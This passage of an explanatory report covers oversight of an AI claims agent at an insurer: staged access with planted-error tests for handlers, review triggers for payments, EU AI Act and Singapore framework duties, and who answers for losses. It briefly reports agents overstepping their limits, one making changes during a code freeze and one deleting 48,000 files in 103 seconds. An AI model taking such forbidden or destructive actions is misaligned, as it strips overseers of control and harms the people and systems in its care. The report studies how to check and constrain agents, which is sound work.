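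A ban alone gives a handler a reason to hide her use of outside tools. The manager can ask handlers what they use these tools for, without penalizing them for their answers, and then supply an approved way to do the same job. If six handlers say they use a chatbot to make letters kinder, the office has learned that the AI agent's letters are too blunt. The office should still forbid putting claimants' medical or bank details into private accounts, and it can enforce that rule by blocking such uploads.

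### Four stages of access

The agent should eventually have the permissions that the claims office settled on. It should start with much less access and gain more only when staff have shown that they can catch the errors the new access makes possible.

| Stage | What the agent can do | Seeded-error test before this stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Open the files for the current claim and point out missing documents | Handlers check its summaries of closed claims, some with a false statement or an omission planted in them | It opens files that have nothing to do with the claim |
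| Drafts | Propose sums and write letters, which a handler sends | Handlers take the 40-claim test and reach the pass mark | The handlers fall below the pass mark in a later test |
| Reversible actions | Update claim records and queue payments, which only a handler can release | Staff find planted wrong entries and restore the earlier version the same day | It makes a change that nobody can reverse |
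| Payments | Pay plain claims of up to $5,000, held until six | Reviewers look for wrong payments planted among the held ones | Errors in the reviewed sample reach the trigger, or one payment breaks a limit |

The office can set the pass mark for drafts by comparing the agent's error rate with the handlers'. On awkward claims, the agent is wrong 16% of the time, and handlers working by hand 8%. If handlers catch a share *h* of the agent's errors, 16% × (1 − *h*) of the claims are still wrong after checking. Handlers therefore have to catch at least half of the agent's errors to bring the error rate down to 8% or less. With 20 handlers facing ten planted errors each, the office should require 115 catches out of 200, because the 95% interval for the true catch rate then starts just above 50%. Handlers should also flag no more than about 10% of the correct claims, because otherwise they could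 pass by flagging everything.

An office whose handlers caught only 40% of the errors would fail the test. It could let the agent draft plain claims but give it read-only access to awkward ones while it improved the handlers' screen and training. If the agent no longer handled leak claims, the remaining awkward claims would contain fewer errors, so the pass mark could be lower. The office should set the agent's stage of access separately for each kind of claim, and the agent should never do more than draft a refusal.

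At the drafts stage, the office could make the same mistake as the lawyers with invented citations. A wrong letter does the same harm whether the agent or a handler sends it, but people may feel that this stage is safe and skip the test because the agent can't send anything.

For payments, the office needs a trigger that reacts to a real deterioration and mostly ignores bad luck. The office handles about 320 plain claims a day, and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. Suppose reviewers check 30 held payments a day, or 150 a week, and the agent goes back a stage if they find five or more errors in a week. At the usual error rate, this would happen by chance in about 1.8% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the error rate rose to 5%, the chance of noticing within the week would depend on the reviewers:

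| Share of errors the reviewers catch | Chance that they find five or more in the week |
|---|---|
| 100% | 87% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 50% | 32% |

The trigger is therefore a good safeguard only when reviewers are not too tired to pay attention, so the test has to include planted payments. Thirty checks of 20 minutes each take ten hours, too much for one handler in an afternoon, and cost $600 a day. But a rise from 1% to 5% would cost the office an extra $25,600 a day, so the office should not try to save money on the checks.

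When the agent's model changes, the agent should also go back a stage until the staff have repeated the test with new errors. In every case, the manager moves the agent back by withdrawing its credentials. If the manager only told it to stop making payments, it could still make them, just as Lemkin's agent could still make changes during his freeze.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Employers in the European Union also have legal duties under the AI Act, as do employers elsewhere if people in the Union use their AI systems' output. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The insurer is therefore a deployer, and its handlers are the people it assigns to oversee the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of these duties and postponed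 others.

| | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, in the present wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
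| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 |

Article 4 has become weaker. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows that organisations previously had to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support its development, and the article states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The regulation's preamble explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones in particular. An annual online course might satisfy the new wording, but the trial with physicians, in which 20 hours of training left people vulnerable to bad advice, suggests that such a course would achieve little beyond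 compliance.

The European Commission's *Article 14* is more specific. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. That last requirement is weak, since Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong and most followed it anyway.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make the related criticism that the Act concentrates on providers and so deals poorly with design and context as causes of automation bias. In the claims office, the supplier could display a good warning about this bias while the manager gave each handler 240 approvals a day.

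The European Commission's *Article 26* covers part of that gap because it requires deployers to support overseers, and a deployer can't easily claim to have supported one who has no time to read. It also requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months, to suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and to tell workers and their representatives before using it at work. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's governance rules.

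The claims office may not have to do any of this, because Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems. In insurance, the Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover as high-risk, but not paying a claim for a burst pipe. An agent that also evaluated handlers or assigned work based on their behaviour could count as high-risk under the Act's employment heading, so the manager should ask a lawyer before adding such a feature. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, so an office whose supplier replaces the model every few months shouldn't count on that exemption.

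### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary model governance framework specifically for agentic AI. Its four parts call on organisations to choose suitable uses and limit the agent's tools and data before deploying it; make named people accountable and require human approval at significant points; test and monitor the agent throughout its life; and give users the information and training they need to meet their own responsibilities.

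The claims office could follow this framework today, whatever its line of business. The EU Act's high-risk rules are binding, but they are narrower and will not apply for a year or more. Article 14 focuses particularly on systems that give information or recommendations to a person who then decides. The Singapore framework covers software that acts, so it begins with what the agent can access, which is what went wrong at Replit and PocketOS. It also advises organisations to audit whether human oversight is working. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

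A voluntary framework has an obvious weakness, of course. The offices most in need of it are the least likely to read it.

### Whether required oversight works

In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assumed that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which Green argued the evidence did not support. He also argued that such policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off each decision.

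An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports the pessimistic view of overseers. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

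Discrimination is especially hard for an individual to catch because it may not be visible in any single case. Suppose the agent recommends paying 80% of claims from one district and 70% of equally good claims from another. A handler who has seen 20 claims from each could easily attribute the gap to chance, but a manager who compares 1,000 from each could not. The experiment is therefore as much evidence that the wrong people were given this job as that they did it badly. It is weaker evidence about errors like a missing flat number, which a handler can find in the file.

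Green would still allow people to oversee the algorithm, but he proposed that an agency first have to justify using it at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. The staged tests are similar on a small scale, since the agent gets no new access until the handlers have shown what they can catch, but the tests lack public review. An insurer could at least have someone outside the claims department read the results, because the manager who sets the pass mark also wants the agent to succeed.

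A fair objection to Green is that a person who reviews a refusal can also listen to the claimant, explain the decision and make an exception, which is valuable even if she misses most of the agent's errors. These benefits are reasons to give claimants a right of appeal to a person with time to hear them, but they do not make a signature on every refusal a safeguard.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to the person who signs. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system may absorb the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

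One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which early accounts blamed largely on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The designers' choice of indicator led the operators to believe the valve was closed. A handler who reads "payment sent" in a record the agent itself wrote is in much the same position.

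Suppliers' statements can help shift responsibility onto users. Passi and Singh point out that when OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". They argue that users then carry the responsibility for failures they were poorly placed to prevent.

The idea is drawn from individual cases and doesn't measure how often blame goes to the wrong person. People can also use it as an excuse. A lawyer who files an invented citation is at fault because he has the reference, the means to look it up and the authority to remove it. Nobody watching 48,000 files disappear in 103 seconds had a comparable chance to step in. Before blaming someone, an investigator should ask whether the person could have known that this kind of error was possible, seen that it was happening, and stopped it in time.

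### Who should answer for what

Suppose the agent pays $4,000 on a plain claim to a firm that did no work. The same loss can be the fault of different people, depending on what went wrong:

| Who answers | If this was the cause | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | It changed the model without notice, or its software ignored a limit that the office had set | The supplier's release records and the payment log |
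| The employer | It gave the agent a key with wider powers than the job needed, or left too few staff to review held payments | The key's permissions and the staffing plan |
| The manager | She moved the agent to the payments stage although the reviewers had failed the test | The test results and the date of her decision |
| The handler | She saw that the invoice did not match the claim, had time to ask, and released the payment anyway | The screen as it was when she approved, and her workload that day |

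More than one row may apply to the same incident. If the key was too powerful and the handler was careless, the employer still has to fix the key, whatever it decides to say to the handler. Investigators should start with the supplier and work down the rows, because those who start with the handler usually find something she could have done better and are tempted to stop there.

All of this requires records, many of which the supplier holds. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents secure access to incident records, an independent review, and a clear procedure for reporting failures. Before the insurer signs the contract, it has to secure terms that give it access to incident records, advance notice of new models, and control over the agent's permissions. If the supplier refuses all three, the insurer would be responsible for things it can neither see nor change, so it should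 limit the agent to writing drafts or buy a different one.

How a court would divide the loss depends on the country and the contract, but the claimant shouldn't have to wait for that to be decided. If the $4,000 went to the wrong firm, the insurer should pay the right one that week and argue with its supplier afterwards.
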